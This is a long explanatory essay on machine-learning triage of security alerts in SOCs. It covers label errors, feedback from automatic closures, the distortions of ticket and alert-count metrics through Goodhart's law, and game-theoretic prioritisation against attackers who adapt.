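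The training data came from six months of alerts that had already passed through Sophos's duplicate removal and filtering rules. Analysts had put 161,886 of these 1,202,868 alerts into 30,194 investigations. An AACT model already running had closed 728,834 alerts, which Turcotte and colleagues removed, leaving 474,034. In tests on data later than the training data, one threshold would have closed 34% of the remaining alerts at a false-negative rate of 1.5%, meaning that the model would have closed 1.5% of the alerts that deserved investigation. Including the alerts that AACT had already closed raises the reduction to about 74%.

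In live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. To measure that rate, Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed, and counted as false negatives those the analysts thought deserved an investigation. An attack that both AACT and the analysts would dismiss therefore counts as a correct closure.

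The rate is low, but it applies to many alerts. If about 13% of the live alerts deserved investigation, as in the training period, AACT would have wrongly closed 1.36% of those, or roughly 5,700. Turcotte and colleagues report less than one wrongly closed alert per client per week. They also report that in all but two cases the same security event had set off other alerts that AACT handled correctly, so the SOC rarely missed an entire incident. Both exceptions came from alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

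This is good evidence that AACT saves work without departing much from what Sophos analysts would do. The other experiment used a public dataset of about 2.7 million alerts from simulated networks, where the labels came from staged attacks instead of analysts. AACT removed 95% of the alerts and missed 9% of the attack-related ones. The two experiments used different alerts and thresholds, so the gap between 9% and 1.36% doesn't measure analyst error. In the simulation, every verdict was also correct and arrived between one and 16 minutes after the alert, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a model learns from wrong verdicts.

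### How a verdict comes to differ from the truth

Some closures are hasty, especially where managers judge analysts by the number of tickets they close. Suppose that, at the loose setting of the running example, analysts close nine of the 90 real alerts as false positives. A model that reproduced every verdict would have a measured false-negative rate of zero while missing 10% of the real alerts. Ndichu and colleagues warn that labels produced under fatigue may contain the same biases the models are meant to correct.

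Analysts also make the opposite mistake of labelling harmless alerts as attacks. In interviews with Alahmadi and colleagues, staff described pressure to report anything suspicious to an outside client, to avoid looking incompetent or being fined. When attacks are rare, even a modest tendency to do this can fill the "attack" label with harmless alerts. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* describes a study in which twelve employees of one SOC judged real alarms from their own workplace and were right in 83% of cases. If analysts were right 83% of the time on both kinds of alert at the loose setting, they would label about 75 real alerts and 170 harmless ones as attacks each day, so fewer than a third of the "attack" labels would be correct. Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and one small study can't give a general error rate. But a developer should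 check the "attack" labels separately, because they can be mostly wrong even when overall accuracy is high.

A benign trigger can mislead the model even when the analyst's verdict is correct. One interviewee told Alahmadi and colleagues that legitimate activity can look the same as a particular kind of malware. The alert doesn't contain the business reason that makes the activity harmless. A model that sees only the alert therefore gets identical inputs with different labels, and if most past cases were legitimate, it will learn to dismiss the malware too.

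The reason for an alert may also be temporary or unknown to the analyst. One SOC saw a huge amount of unusual ping traffic (short messages that test whether a machine responds), which the networking team could not explain because someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. Reaching the right verdict on those alerts depended on whether the analyst had heard about the tool. Another interviewee said that clients may call an alarm a false positive just because they already know about the activity, so identical alerts can get different labels at two clients.

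#### Selective labels

Analysts give verdicts only on alerts, so an attack that raises no alert never gets a verdict. This is a selective-labels problem, because the system whose mistakes a developer wants to study also determines which cases get a label.

At the strict setting, the detector raises alerts on 60 of the 100 attack events. A triage filter with AACT's false-negative rate would pass about 59 of them to an analyst. The filter's reported miss rate would be 1.36%, but analysts would never see 41 of the 100 attacks, and improving the filter could recover at most one of those.

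The problem is worse when a developer uses the verdicts to train the detector itself. The strict setting produces about 160 verdicts a day from 1,000,000 events. If the developer treats all the other events as harmless, 40 of the 100 attack events are mislabeled in the training data.

#### Verdicts that change later

A verdict can change after a client complains or an investigation turns up new evidence. At Sophos, clients report most of the mislabelled alerts, and analysts correct them before the next model is trained. But AACT's live scores also use the counts of recent verdicts, so an error affects those scores as soon as an analyst makes it. AACT's longest window is 30 days, so a wrong verdict that takes longer than that to correct counts for the whole window. The Illinois centre's investigations took 53 days on average, so corrections that late are plausible.

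Late verdicts also make testing harder. A developer may compute the features of an old alert from labels that analysts added or corrected afterwards, which gives the model information it would not have had at the time. To avoid this, Turcotte and colleagues added a delay to the verdicts in their simulation. For a fair test, the SOC has to store when analysts made and changed each verdict, as well as its latest value.

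### When automatic closures become training data

Once a triage model closes alerts, its decisions enter the same records as the analysts' verdicts. If the next model is trained on all closed alerts, it learns partly from the previous model's predictions.

Suppose one kind of alert fires 1,000 times a month. At the earlier prices of $20 for a false alert and $5,000 for a missed attack event, an alert is worth reading if it has more than a 0.4% chance of being real. In the first month, analysts read all 1,000 and correctly find three attacks, or 0.3%. The model therefore starts closing these alerts automatically and recording them as false positives. From the second month, 20 of the 1,000 alerts each month are real.

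| Month | Real attacks | Who decides | Attacks recorded | Recorded share to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Analysts | 3 | 0.30% |
| 2 | 20 | Model | 0 | 0.15% |
| 3 | 20 | Model | 0 | 0.10% |
| 4 | 20 | Model | 0 | 0.075% |

The true share is now 2%, five times the level at which reading the alerts pays for itself, but each new model is trained on records that make the alerts look safer than before. By the end of the fourth month the SOC has missed 60 attack events, at a cost of $300,000, to save $58,800 of reading. A false-negative rate calculated from the records of those three months would show no misses. Closing the alerts in the first month was not a mistake, because it was cheaper than reading them at the time.

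Sophos removes automatic closures from the training data to prevent this. In the example, removing them would stop the recorded share from falling but leave it at 0.3%, still below the threshold. Detecting the change would require new human verdicts, and supplying them is a second purpose of the sample that Sophos sends to its analysts.

Removing the closures also changes the mix of alerts that the model learns from. Analysts investigated 13% of the alerts in the full Sophos data and 34% of those in the training data. Elkan's correction for changed proportions may not be enough, because the earlier model had scored the removed alerts as least likely to need an investigation. The harmless alerts that remain are probably harder cases, so probabilities learned from the training data may be badly calibrated for the full stream.

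Old verdicts can also influence new ones through the analysts. AACT displays a threat score from 0 to 10 with the main reasons for it, such as how often analysts investigated similar alerts. If the score influences an analyst, the new verdict partly repeats the old ones but enters the training data as a human decision. Turcotte and colleagues say only that they prevent a *direct* feedback loop. Hiding the score for some alerts until the analyst has decided would show how much it affects verdicts.

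### What published systems learn from

AACT is unusual in having so many real verdicts. Ndichu and colleagues collected 119 records on alert screening published up to 2026 and analysed 87 of them as core studies. Only nine used data from a real SOC or an operational deployment, and they disclose that four of those were by members of their own team. Another 65 relied on public benchmarks or simulations with defined attacks, and the remaining 13 relied on more limited evidence.

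Benchmark labels usually come from a source other than analyst verdicts. About two thirds of the filtering studies used CICIDS2017 or its 2018 successor, which record whether each connection belonged to a staged attack but contain no alert queue or analyst verdicts. A model trained on these datasets does not learn analysts' mistakes, but its developer cannot use the data to test how it would handle benign triggers or a client's unusual habits. Even studies of learning from feedback may not involve analysts. One system that learns when to defer to a person used simulated feedback on benchmark data.

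Microsoft's GUIDE dataset is the main public exception. According to Ndichu and colleagues, it contains a million real incidents with triage verdicts, 1.6 million alerts and 13 million pieces of evidence, from about 6,100 organisations. An incident groups related alerts, so a developer who gives every alert its incident's verdict may label a harmless alert as part of an attack. The investigations at Sophos present the same difficulty.

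Ndichu and colleagues call GUIDE the largest public collection of alerts in their inventory but list several gaps. It doesn't record how long an analyst took to decide or which searches the analyst ran, so a developer can't pick out hasty closures. It also omits how critical a machine is and who uses it, although these details often explain a benign verdict. And it covers less than the six months they consider necessary for studying how alerts change over time. GUIDE is therefore well suited to testing whether a model can reproduce analysts' verdicts across many organisations, but much less so to checking whether those verdicts were right.

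Most studies score their models with precision, recall, the area under the ROC curve and similar measures. Ndichu and colleagues found this even among systems that rank alerts, where the order of the alerts is what matters. For filters, they recommend reporting the share of alerts removed at a fixed false-negative rate, such as 2%. For rankings, they recommend a score that counts only as many alerts as analysts can read in a day and gives more credit for real attacks near the top. Both measures are closer to the decision a SOC has to make, but any errors in the labels still affect them.

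The scores also depend on how a study treats alerts that the model leaves unscored. DeepCASE, an earlier system, groups similar sequences of alerts so that analysts can label a whole group together. When Turcotte and colleagues ran it on their simulated data, it left an average of 8,558 of 127,152 test alerts unscored, and about three quarters of those were attack-related. Its recall was 93% on the alerts it scored and 67% on all test alerts. An analyst would have to read the unscored alerts, so the lower figure understates what the whole SOC would catch, but the higher figure excludes the cases that were hardest for the system.

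### The case for imitation

Analysts know things that no benchmark contains, and their past verdicts capture some of that knowledge even when nobody wrote down the reason. In a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 17 of 20 practitioners agreed that awareness of the network's state helped them judge whether alerts were accurate, and none disagreed. If a company runs its own scanner every night, for example, its record of dismissed scanning alerts is a reasonable guide to the next one. The same alert at a quieter company may deserve an investigation. Turcotte and colleagues found that features specific to each client generally influenced AACT's predictions more than features pooled across clients.

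Analyst verdicts are also the only source of labels on this scale. The Illinois centre's alert logs contain only eleven successful attacks, while Sophos analysts put 161,886 alerts into investigations in six months. Many of those alerts were probably harmless, but a classifier can learn much more from them than from eleven attacks. The labels come from work the analysts have to do anyway.

A model can be more reliable than the analysts who label its training data. If analysts make different mistakes, a model trained on many verdicts on similar alerts will tend to average the mistakes out, and it isn't affected by fatigue. Turcotte and colleagues argue that analysts mislabel more as their workload grows, so closing routine alerts may improve the verdicts on the rest. This is plausible, but they do not measure it.

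Averaging does not correct mistakes that analysts share. If everyone in a SOC believes a certain alert is noise, the model will learn to label it as noise with high confidence. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to verdicts that several analysts reached independently. Weighting by agreement would help with individual slips but reinforce shared mistakes.

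Asking analysts for their reasons might expose shared mistakes, but the study of twelve employees suggests that this would be hard. Most could tell true alarms from false ones, but they rarely justified their answers correctly. Imitating analysts' verdicts is therefore safest for common alerts that several analysts have judged and clients have had time to dispute. It is weakest for new kinds of alerts, which have no past verdicts to imitate.

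## What happens when alert and ticket counts become targets

When an analyst closes an alert, the closure can become a training label, and it also counts toward the figures managers use to judge the security operations center (SOC). Some managers want the detector to raise fewer alerts, while others want analysts to close more tickets, the records analysts open when they work on alerts. Software counts both automatically, but neither count measures whether anyone caught an attack.

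Such targets are common. SC Media's *New research reveals flaws in security team performance metrics* reports on a survey of more than 900 security leaders in the United States, Europe and Australia by the research firm IDC. The most common measure of a team was the number of incidents it handled, at 34.9%, followed by mean time to respond, at 32.2%. The number of alerts was at 23.4% and the reduction of false positives at 22.4%. The survey's sponsors, Tines and Amazon Web Services, sell products to security teams, and the article is also sponsored. The article doesn't say whether teams judged by alerts were supposed to have more or fewer.

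### How to lower an alert count

A SOC can lower its alert count in at least five ways, and only better detection reliably improves security.

| Method | What changes | Does it help security? |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection | The detector separates attacks from harmless events more accurately | Yes |
| Higher threshold | The detector ignores events that look less suspicious | Only if analysts could not have read the extra alerts |
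| Muted rule | One kind of event no longer raises alerts | Only if events of that kind are always harmless |
| Merged alerts | One item replaces several alerts about the same activity | Yes, if the alerts belong together and the analyst can still see them |
| Automatic closure | Software closes alerts before an analyst reads them | Only if the closures are nearly always right |

In the running example, moving from the loose setting to the strict one cuts daily alerts from about 1,090 to 160, or 85%, and raises precision from 8% to 38%. An ordinary dashboard shows both improvements. Missed attack events also rise from 10 to 40 a day, but no dashboard shows this because the SOC doesn't know about those events.

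Ranking by alert count can even put the strict setting ahead of a better detector. Suppose a new detector kept the loose setting's 90% detection rate and had a tenth of its false-positive rate. It would raise 190 alerts a day and catch 30 more attack events than the strict setting. A manager choosing by alert count would still pick the strict setting, because it raises only 160 alerts a day.

Merging alerts is often the safest of the other methods. The compromised database server in Illinois set off 1,100 alerts in under four hours, and a single item with a rising counter would have given an analyst as much information as 1,100 separate ones. The danger is that a harmless alert and a real one are grouped together and an analyst closes both with one verdict.

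Muting a rule is riskier because it silences a whole category of alerts. The SOC whose client sold a folding table could have ended the false alarms by muting its rule for "drop table" commands, but it would also have stopped getting alerts about real attempts to delete that client's database. An exception for the shop's product pages would have been safer. Automatic closure at least leaves a record of each alert, so analysts can check a sample later.

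The count also depends on things outside the alert queue. Alerts about an outdated version of Java stop when a company replaces it, but a data source also raises no alerts if nobody has written rules for it, so a low count doesn't show that a network is safe. The security company Kaspersky found that active detection rules covered an average of 43% of the data sources in the SOCs it assessed, and only about 30% in those with the most data, according to ITWeb's *Addressing the 57% blind spot*. Databases and web servers were among the sources that SOCs most often left uncovered. Kaspersky sells the consulting that finds such gaps, so its clients may not be typical.

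Advocates of fewer alerts usually want more than a lower count. In *Security Theatre*, Ontinue, a company that monitors security for its clients, calls a "quiet SOC" the ideal state and describes the goal as lowering alert volume while increasing detection. This goal is reasonable, but the alert count measures only the volume.

### When fewer alerts do help

Suppose ten analysts can each investigate 30 alerts a day, or 300 in all, and take them in random order. At the loose setting, they read 28% of the alerts and find about 25 attack events. The strict setting flags fewer attack events, but the analysts can read every alert, so they find 60.

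The advantage disappears once the team is large enough to read more than about 727 alerts a day. Above that number, analysts find more at the loose setting, even if they read the alerts in random order.

| Investigations a day | Loose, random order | Strict, random order | Loose, ranked by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 38 | 38 |
| 300 | 25 | 60 | 65 |
| 800 | 66 | 60 | 81 |
| 1,090 | 90 | 60 | 90 |

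Analysts can avoid choosing between the strict and loose settings by working down the loose queue in order of score, as the last column shows. They read the strict setting's 160 alerts first, so they do at least as well as they would at that setting. The column assumes that the score doesn't help order alerts within the first 160 or within the rest, and a score that did would give better results. But ranking leaves the alert count at 1,090, so a manager whose target is fewer alerts gets no credit for it.

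Ranking helps only if the real attacks come near the top. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a comparison of a water utility and an organisation that provided government services. Its red teams, testers who covertly imitate attackers, had tested both at the same time with nearly identical methods. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the utility isolated three computers, whose users had fallen for phishing emails, within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, while the other organisation never noticed the attack.

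According to Security Affairs' *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, that organisation's SOC was receiving thousands of false-positive alerts, many with a higher severity than the alerts from the intrusion. Analysts working in order of severity could have done worse than analysts picking at random. The SOC's analysts eventually reviewed some of the real alerts, could not identify the owner or purpose of the system involved, and closed them as a false positive. After reaching the organisation's cloud accounts, the red team also read SOC staff's emails to check whether anyone had detected the attack.

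CISA concludes that SOCs should filter out normal business activity so that unusual events stand out, and the case supports that advice. It is weaker evidence about alert volume alone, because WaterISAC notes that staff at the organisation that missed the attack were also unsure who had the authority to act. With a shorter queue, they still wouldn't have known who owned the server, though they might have had time to find out. The utility detected the red team faster, but the team still eventually took full control of both networks.

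### Rewarding analysts for closing tickets

A target for closed tickets gives analysts an incentive to investigate less, since that is the easiest way to close more alerts. An analyst who investigates 30 alerts in an eight-hour day spends 16 minutes on each. If ten analysts had to clear the whole loose queue, each would have to close 109 alerts a day, which leaves under four and a half minutes per alert.

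In the extreme case, the analysts close every alert as a false positive without reading it. They are right about 92% of the time, because 1,000 of the 1,090 alerts are harmless. Their manager sees an empty queue, 1,090 closed tickets and very short handling times, while the attacks behind the other 90 alerts continue.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this argument in an April 2026 post by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, titled *Could your choice of metrics be harming your SOC?* Risky Bulletin's *UK NCSC blasts SOC metrics* lists the four measures he criticises: tickets processed, time taken to close a ticket, detection rules written and volume of logs collected. The two ticket measures reward analysts for closing alerts as false positives. Counting rules encourages staff to write many poor ones, which raise more false alerts. Help Net Security's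 *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* explains that collecting logs by volume can leave a SOC with less room for useful logs, so it has to delete them sooner.

Chismon writes that the NCSC has seen promising SOCs "rendered entirely ineffective" by badly chosen metrics, and that no metrics would be better than bad ones. This claim is based on the agency's experience, not a measured comparison. But the mechanism is simple and requires only that analysts respond to what their managers reward.

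According to Infosecurity Magazine, Chismon recommends hard limits on false-positive rates when a SOC decides whether to adopt a detection rule. Such a limit covers only false positives, so someone writing a rule can meet it by making the rule so narrow that it misses most attacks. Chismon also suggests tracking how many threat reports analysts have read and acted on and which certifications they hold. An analyst could improve on both measures without getting better at finding intruders.

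A SOC can have targets for closing tickets and for reducing alerts at the same time, and each can worsen the other's effects. Analysts with a ticket target quickly close a noisy rule's alerts as false positives. An engineer with a target for fewer alerts then sees in the records that nearly all of the rule's alerts were marked false, and mutes it. The analysts and the engineer have met their targets, and the records support both decisions, although nobody has investigated whether the rule was detecting real attacks.

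The targets can also conflict. Merging the 1,100 Illinois alerts into one would please a manager who wants fewer alerts, but it would leave an analyst with 1,099 fewer easy tickets to close.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These failures have different causes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal. In their notation, G(s) is the value of a state s according to the true goal, and M(s) is its value according to the metric. Whoever uses the metric (the "regulator") cannot observe G, so they accept only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c.

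Noise alone can cause *regressional* Goodhart. If M equals G plus a random error, the states with the highest M tend to have large errors as well as high G. Suppose a manager wants to promote the most productive analyst and chooses the one who closed the most tickets last month. Some of that analyst's lead came from luck in which tickets arrived. If luck accounts for half the variance in ticket counts, and luck and productivity are both normally distributed, an analyst who closed ten more tickets than average is probably only about five tickets better than average.

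Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems to be the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. Both can be true, because a manager can discount the winner's score and still not know which of the leading analysts was lucky.

*Extremal* Goodhart appears when optimisation moves a system outside the range where people observed the relationship between proxy and goal. In the running example, analysts investigate 300 randomly chosen alerts a day and find 25 attack events from a queue of 1,090 alerts. As the SOC raises the threshold, the queue shrinks and analysts find more attack events, up to about 65 when the queue reaches 300 alerts (assuming that real and false alerts drop out at an even rate between the 1,090-alert and 160-alert settings). Analysts can then read the whole queue, so each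 further cut removes alerts they would have read. They find 60 attack events at 160 alerts and none at zero.

A manager who watched the queue shrink from 1,090 to 300 would have good data showing that fewer alerts meant more attacks found, but would be wrong to keep cutting alerts. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. They distinguish it from model insufficiency, where the same relationship holds everywhere but the regulator has learned an oversimplified version of it from a narrow range of data.

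In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A successful attack usually leaves records in a log, and a rule that matches those records raises an alert, so fewer alerts can be a sign of fewer attacks. Muting the rule lowers the count without reducing attacks, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Switching off the log has the same result, because the rule then has no records to match. They point out that this failure can occur even when the regulator fully understood how the system worked beforehand.

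*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone else with different aims. Attackers are the obvious case, but Manheim and Garrabrant also include "cobra effects", named after a possibly legendary episode in colonial India when the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, an analyst who both maintains detection rules and has a ticket target has a reason not to fix a noisy rule, because it steadily produces tickets that take seconds to close.

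The categories overlap. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of the scheme, doubts that the original law was about regressional effects and objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. Muting a rule, for example, is causal Goodhart if a manager does it believing that a lower count means a safer network, and adversarial if an engineer does it to earn a bonus. The distinction is still of some practical use, because an explanation might stop the manager, while the engineer already understands the problem and would need a different incentive.

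El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the goal and the metric, and that it gets worse as the distribution leaves more room for extreme discrepancies. When analysts mute rules, that distribution probably has a long tail, since most muted rules would never have caught anything but one might have caught the break-in that exposes the whole customer database. Nobody seems to have measured the distribution for a SOC, so the result is a reason for caution, not a prediction of how much damage to expect.

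### Eleven student analysts

Gwavava and Morin, in *Mismatched SOCs* (2025), compared such counts with a manager's judgement in a university SOC staffed by eleven part-time student analysts. They ranked each student on four performance indicators: average time to close a ticket, tickets closed, tickets weighted by severity, and average time spent on false positives. They then added the four ranks to get an overall order. They also drew nine expectations from interviews with the university's security chief and the SOC manager, including work ethic, curiosity, collaboration and technical proficiency, and asked the manager to rate every student on each one from −2 to 2.

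The students' ranking on the indicators barely agrees with their ranking in the manager's ratings. The rank correlation between the two published orders is about −0.12, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no association. One student came first in both, but the student with the fewest closed tickets was tenth on the indicators and second in the ratings. The student who came last on the indicators was fourth in the ratings, and one who tied for second on the indicators was ninth.

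With only eleven students, that figure is compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The individual indicators are more suggestive. The students' ranks for ticket time and for time on false positives are identical, so the overall score counts speed twice. Speed alone has a rank correlation of about −0.5 with the manager's order, so faster students tended to get lower ratings. The number of tickets closed has a weak positive correlation of about 0.2. This pattern fits the NCSC's warning about closing tickets quickly, but with so few students it could be chance.

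Gwavava and Morin suggest that one student, who had the fastest times but handled few tickets and few severe ones, may have been choosing easy work. They conclude that analysts appear to have an incentive to neglect the SOC's goals in pursuit of better scores. The study doesn't show that anyone did this, because it doesn't compare behaviour before and after the students knew about the indicators. They also state that the indicators accurately measure technical proficiency, but in their own results a student who tied for second on the indicators received a negative rating for technical proficiency.

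The larger limitation is that the manager's ratings are one person's opinion, largely about attitude and teamwork, and nobody checked which students caught attacks. A slow analyst whom the manager likes may be a careful investigator or may just be slow. The study therefore shows that ticket figures and a manager's opinion can differ widely, but it doesn't establish which better reflects good security.

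### What the counts are good for

A SOC needs counts to know how much work is coming in. In the running example, the loose setting produces 1,090 alerts a day for a team that can investigate 300, so the backlog grows by 790 a day. A 2025 article published by the Cloud Security Alliance recommends watching how much of a team's capacity is in use, and its author warns that decision quality drops sharply above about 70%.

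The article refers to Kingman's equation, a result from queueing theory. Under this equation, the average wait rises roughly in proportion to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. That factor is 2.3 at 70%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, so a team that looks only slightly busier can have a much longer queue. The equation doesn't account for the quality of decisions, so that part of the warning needs separate evidence.

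To stay at 70% of capacity, with each analyst investigating 30 alerts a day, the SOC would need 52 analysts at the loose setting and 8 at the strict one. Whether catching 30 more attack events a day justifies 44 more analysts depends on how much harm a missed event does. Either way, the manager needs the alert count to work out how many analysts to request.

In *Achieving Autonomic Security Operations* (2022), which describes Google's own practice, Nguyen and Chuvakin imagine a manager who sees that an analyst handles 30 alerts a day and sets a goal of 35. If 5,000 alerts arrive each day, an analyst who meets the goal ignores 4,965 of them instead of 4,970. The goal changes almost nothing, whereas the 5,000 alerts were a clear sign that the SOC needed to hire, automate or filter. Google's detection teams still review the volume of events every week, but they do so to find out what caused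 a change, such as a new data source or a faulty automated process.

Chismon takes a similar view. He accepts that a SOC manager may track ticket numbers to monitor the service's health from week to week, but he would not report them to senior leaders, and arguably not to the analysts either. Keeping the numbers from analysts reduces their temptation to improve them, but it does less to reduce the manager's temptation to mute a noisy rule.

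### Time to detect and time to respond

The NCSC wants SOCs to ask whether they detect and respond to attacks in good time, instead of counting tickets. Time to detect runs from the start of an attack until the SOC notices it, and time to respond runs from then until the SOC acts. Both are much closer to the security goal than a ticket count, but they are hard to observe, and a SOC can improve them without improving its defence.

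Chismon concedes that measurement is difficult, since an organisation with several layers of defence should rarely have an attacker inside. The Illinois centre had eleven successful attacks in about four years, or fewer than three a year. Over its longer history, investigators could date the start of only about half the attacks. An annual average might therefore be based on one or two cases, and a change from one year to the next would mean very little.

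The definitions are also loose enough to allow different figures for the same incident. In the Illinois break-in, the time to detect was two minutes if the first alert counts as detection, and almost three and a half hours if an analyst had to recognise the attack. A SOC could truthfully report two minutes even though the server spent the night attacking other machines.

Starting the measurement late has the same effect. Gwavava and Morin's "mean time to remediation" begins when an analyst opens the ticket. An alert that waits six hours in the queue and takes five minutes to close would be recorded as five minutes, and closing it unread would shorten the time further. Nguyen and Chuvakin warn that when a SOC treats the time taken to address an alert as its time to detect and presses analysts to shorten it, defenders miss things and attackers gain.

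An average response time can hide a very slow response to an important alert. In Nguyen and Chuvakin's example, an average of 20 minutes could mean that every alert took about 20 minutes, or that nearly all took five minutes and one took six hours. They suggest the slow one was probably the most dangerous. Google's teams therefore also track the 5th and 95th percentiles, but these may still miss the slow alert. If 23 alerts take five minutes each and one takes six hours, the average is just under 20 minutes and the 95th percentile is still five minutes.

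Average detection time also leaves out attacks that the SOC never detects. Suppose a SOC finds nine intrusions in a year, six after one hour each and three subtle ones after 100 hours each. Its average is 34 hours. If it raises its thresholds and never finds the subtle ones, the average falls to one hour, even though the SOC now misses a third of the intrusions.

Even honestly defined measures can distort a team's work. CyberCX observes that a team judged by its average triage time may investigate as little as possible, and that one judged only by the accuracy of its verdicts may spend too long checking that all the data agree. A SOC can pair measures that fail in opposite directions, but the pair will still leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Simulated attacks, which Chismon recommends because real intrusions are so rare, can help with this. The testers know when their attack began, so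 if the SOC never notices it, the manager can record a failure instead of leaving the attack out of the average.

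## Attackers who adapt to the alert ranking

A simulated attack tests whether a SOC would catch the techniques the testers chose. Once real attackers have some idea of which alerts analysts read, they can choose other techniques. This is a case of adversarial Goodhart.

Fitting an objective to past attacks assumes that future attacks will raise the same kinds of alerts in similar proportions. If the learned ranking puts one kind of alert at the bottom, an attacker who raises only that kind is unlikely to be caught. Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, in *Don’t Bury your Head in Warnings*, give the example of a SOC that inspects alerts only from its most valuable systems. An attacker who learns this can attack the less valuable ones indefinitely. Ndichu and colleagues note that overloaded analysts create similar blind spots when they suppress whole categories of alerts or skim the queue for high-severity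 ones.

Attackers can also trigger false alerts on purpose. The security operations center (SOC) then has to pay for more analysts or leave more real alerts unread. In both cases, the classifier would score as well as before on the old data.

### Alert prioritisation as a game

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (2017), Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues modelled alert ranking with an attacker who responds to it. They knew of no earlier work that did so. The defender has a budget for investigating alerts and chooses the order in which to investigate the different types. The defender can draw this order at random, with a set probability for each possible order. The attacker knows these probabilities but not the order drawn, and picks one attack. This assumption about the attacker's knowledge follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure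 even if the opponent knows how it works.

Write P(o, a) for the probability that order o leads analysts to detect attack a. If they miss it, the attacker gains G and the defender loses L, both of which depend on the attack. Mounting the attack costs the attacker K either way. The payoffs are

attacker's expected gain = (1 − P(o, a)) × G − K,

defender's expected loss = (1 − P(o, a)) × L.

The attacker chooses the attack with the highest expected gain over the possible orders. The defender sets the probabilities so that this choice does as little damage as possible. False alerts carry no separate penalty here, but they matter because they use up the budget.

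Laszka and colleagues proved that finding the best probabilities is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They tested a faster approximation on five days of access logs from a hospital's patient records, where the "attack" was an employee misusing access to a record. In a sample of 12 patients and six alert types, the approximation came very close to the best policy. They didn't compare that policy with a fixed ranking, so the experiment doesn't measure how much randomising helps.

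### A worked example with two types of alert

Suppose 200 type-A alerts and 200 type-B alerts arrive each day, and analysts can read only 200 of the 400. An attack on the customer database raises one type-A alert, and an attack on a staff laptop raises one type-B alert. If nobody reads the alert, the database attack does $50,000 of damage and the laptop attack does $20,000. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, and either attack costs nothing to mount.

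| Policy | Expected loss, database attack | Expected loss, laptop attack | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always read type A | $0 | $20,000 | Laptop |
| Always read type B | $50,000 | $0 | Database |
| Read type A with probability 5/7, otherwise type B | $14,286 | $14,286 | Either |

The attacker always succeeds under either fixed ranking. The random policy catches 71% of database attacks and 29% of laptop attacks. If x is the probability of reading type A, the two attacks cause equal expected losses when 50,000(1 − x) = 20,000x, which gives x = 5/7. At any other value, the attacker would choose the attack with the higher expected loss.

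Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* that a game between an attacker and a defender may have no stable pair of fixed choices. In their example, the defender has one perfect sensor and two routes to protect. The attacker prefers the uncovered route, so the defender wants to move the sensor there, and then the attacker wants to switch routes.

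Instead of reading only one type each day, analysts could read about 143 type-A alerts and 57 type-B alerts, chosen at random within each type. This would catch single-alert attacks as often as the policy in the table, and attacks that raise several alerts more often. If the database attack raised two type-A alerts, the split would catch it 92% of the time, against 71% for the table's policy.

### How Tong and colleagues learn a policy

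*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2020) extended the game to many rounds and let both sides respond to the queue as it changes. Each round represents a fixed period, 30 minutes in the experiments.

The state consists of the number of unread alerts of each type, the attacks in progress, and the alerts that each attack has raised. The attacker sees all of this, but the defender sees only the unread alert counts. In each round, the attacker chooses a set of attacks that fits within an attack budget, and the defender chooses how many alerts of each type to investigate.

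An attack succeeds if analysts read none of its alerts. Suppose N alerts of one type are waiting, S of them come from the attack, and analysts read n at random. The probability that they miss all S is

C(N − S, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. If the attack raises several types of alert, these probabilities multiply. For the database attack above, with N = 200, S = 1 and n = 143, the result is 57/200, or 28.5%.

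The defender's reward in each round is minus the total loss from attacks that escaped investigation, and the attacker's reward is the opposite. Later rounds count slightly less than earlier ones. Shortcuts that just shorten the queue or close more tickets don't raise the defender's reward. However, calculating the reward requires knowing which uninvestigated alerts came from attacks, so training has to take place in a simulation.

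Each side learns with two neural networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates how good they are. There are too many possible sets of alerts to consider one by one, so the defender's network divides the budget among alert types. The attacker's network gives each attack a probability, scaled so that the attacks stay within the attack budget on average.

If each side trained only against the other's latest policy, they could go round in circles, as the laptop and database attackers would. Tong and colleagues avoid this with a double-oracle loop, in which an "oracle" is a procedure that finds a best response to the opponent:

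1. Give each side a few simple policies, such as spreading its budget evenly.
2. Estimate the defender's loss for every pair of policies and put the results in a table.
3. Use linear programming to find each side's best random mixture of the policies in the table.
4. Train a new policy for each side against the other side's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the table and repeat, until neither does appreciably better than the mixture already found.

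The loop finished in fewer than 15 rounds in the experiments, but this isn't guaranteed, because there are infinitely many possible policies. Training also finds only an approximate best response. If the attacker's training fails to find a better attack, the loop can stop too early and the defender will seem safer than it is.

### The intrusion and fraud experiments

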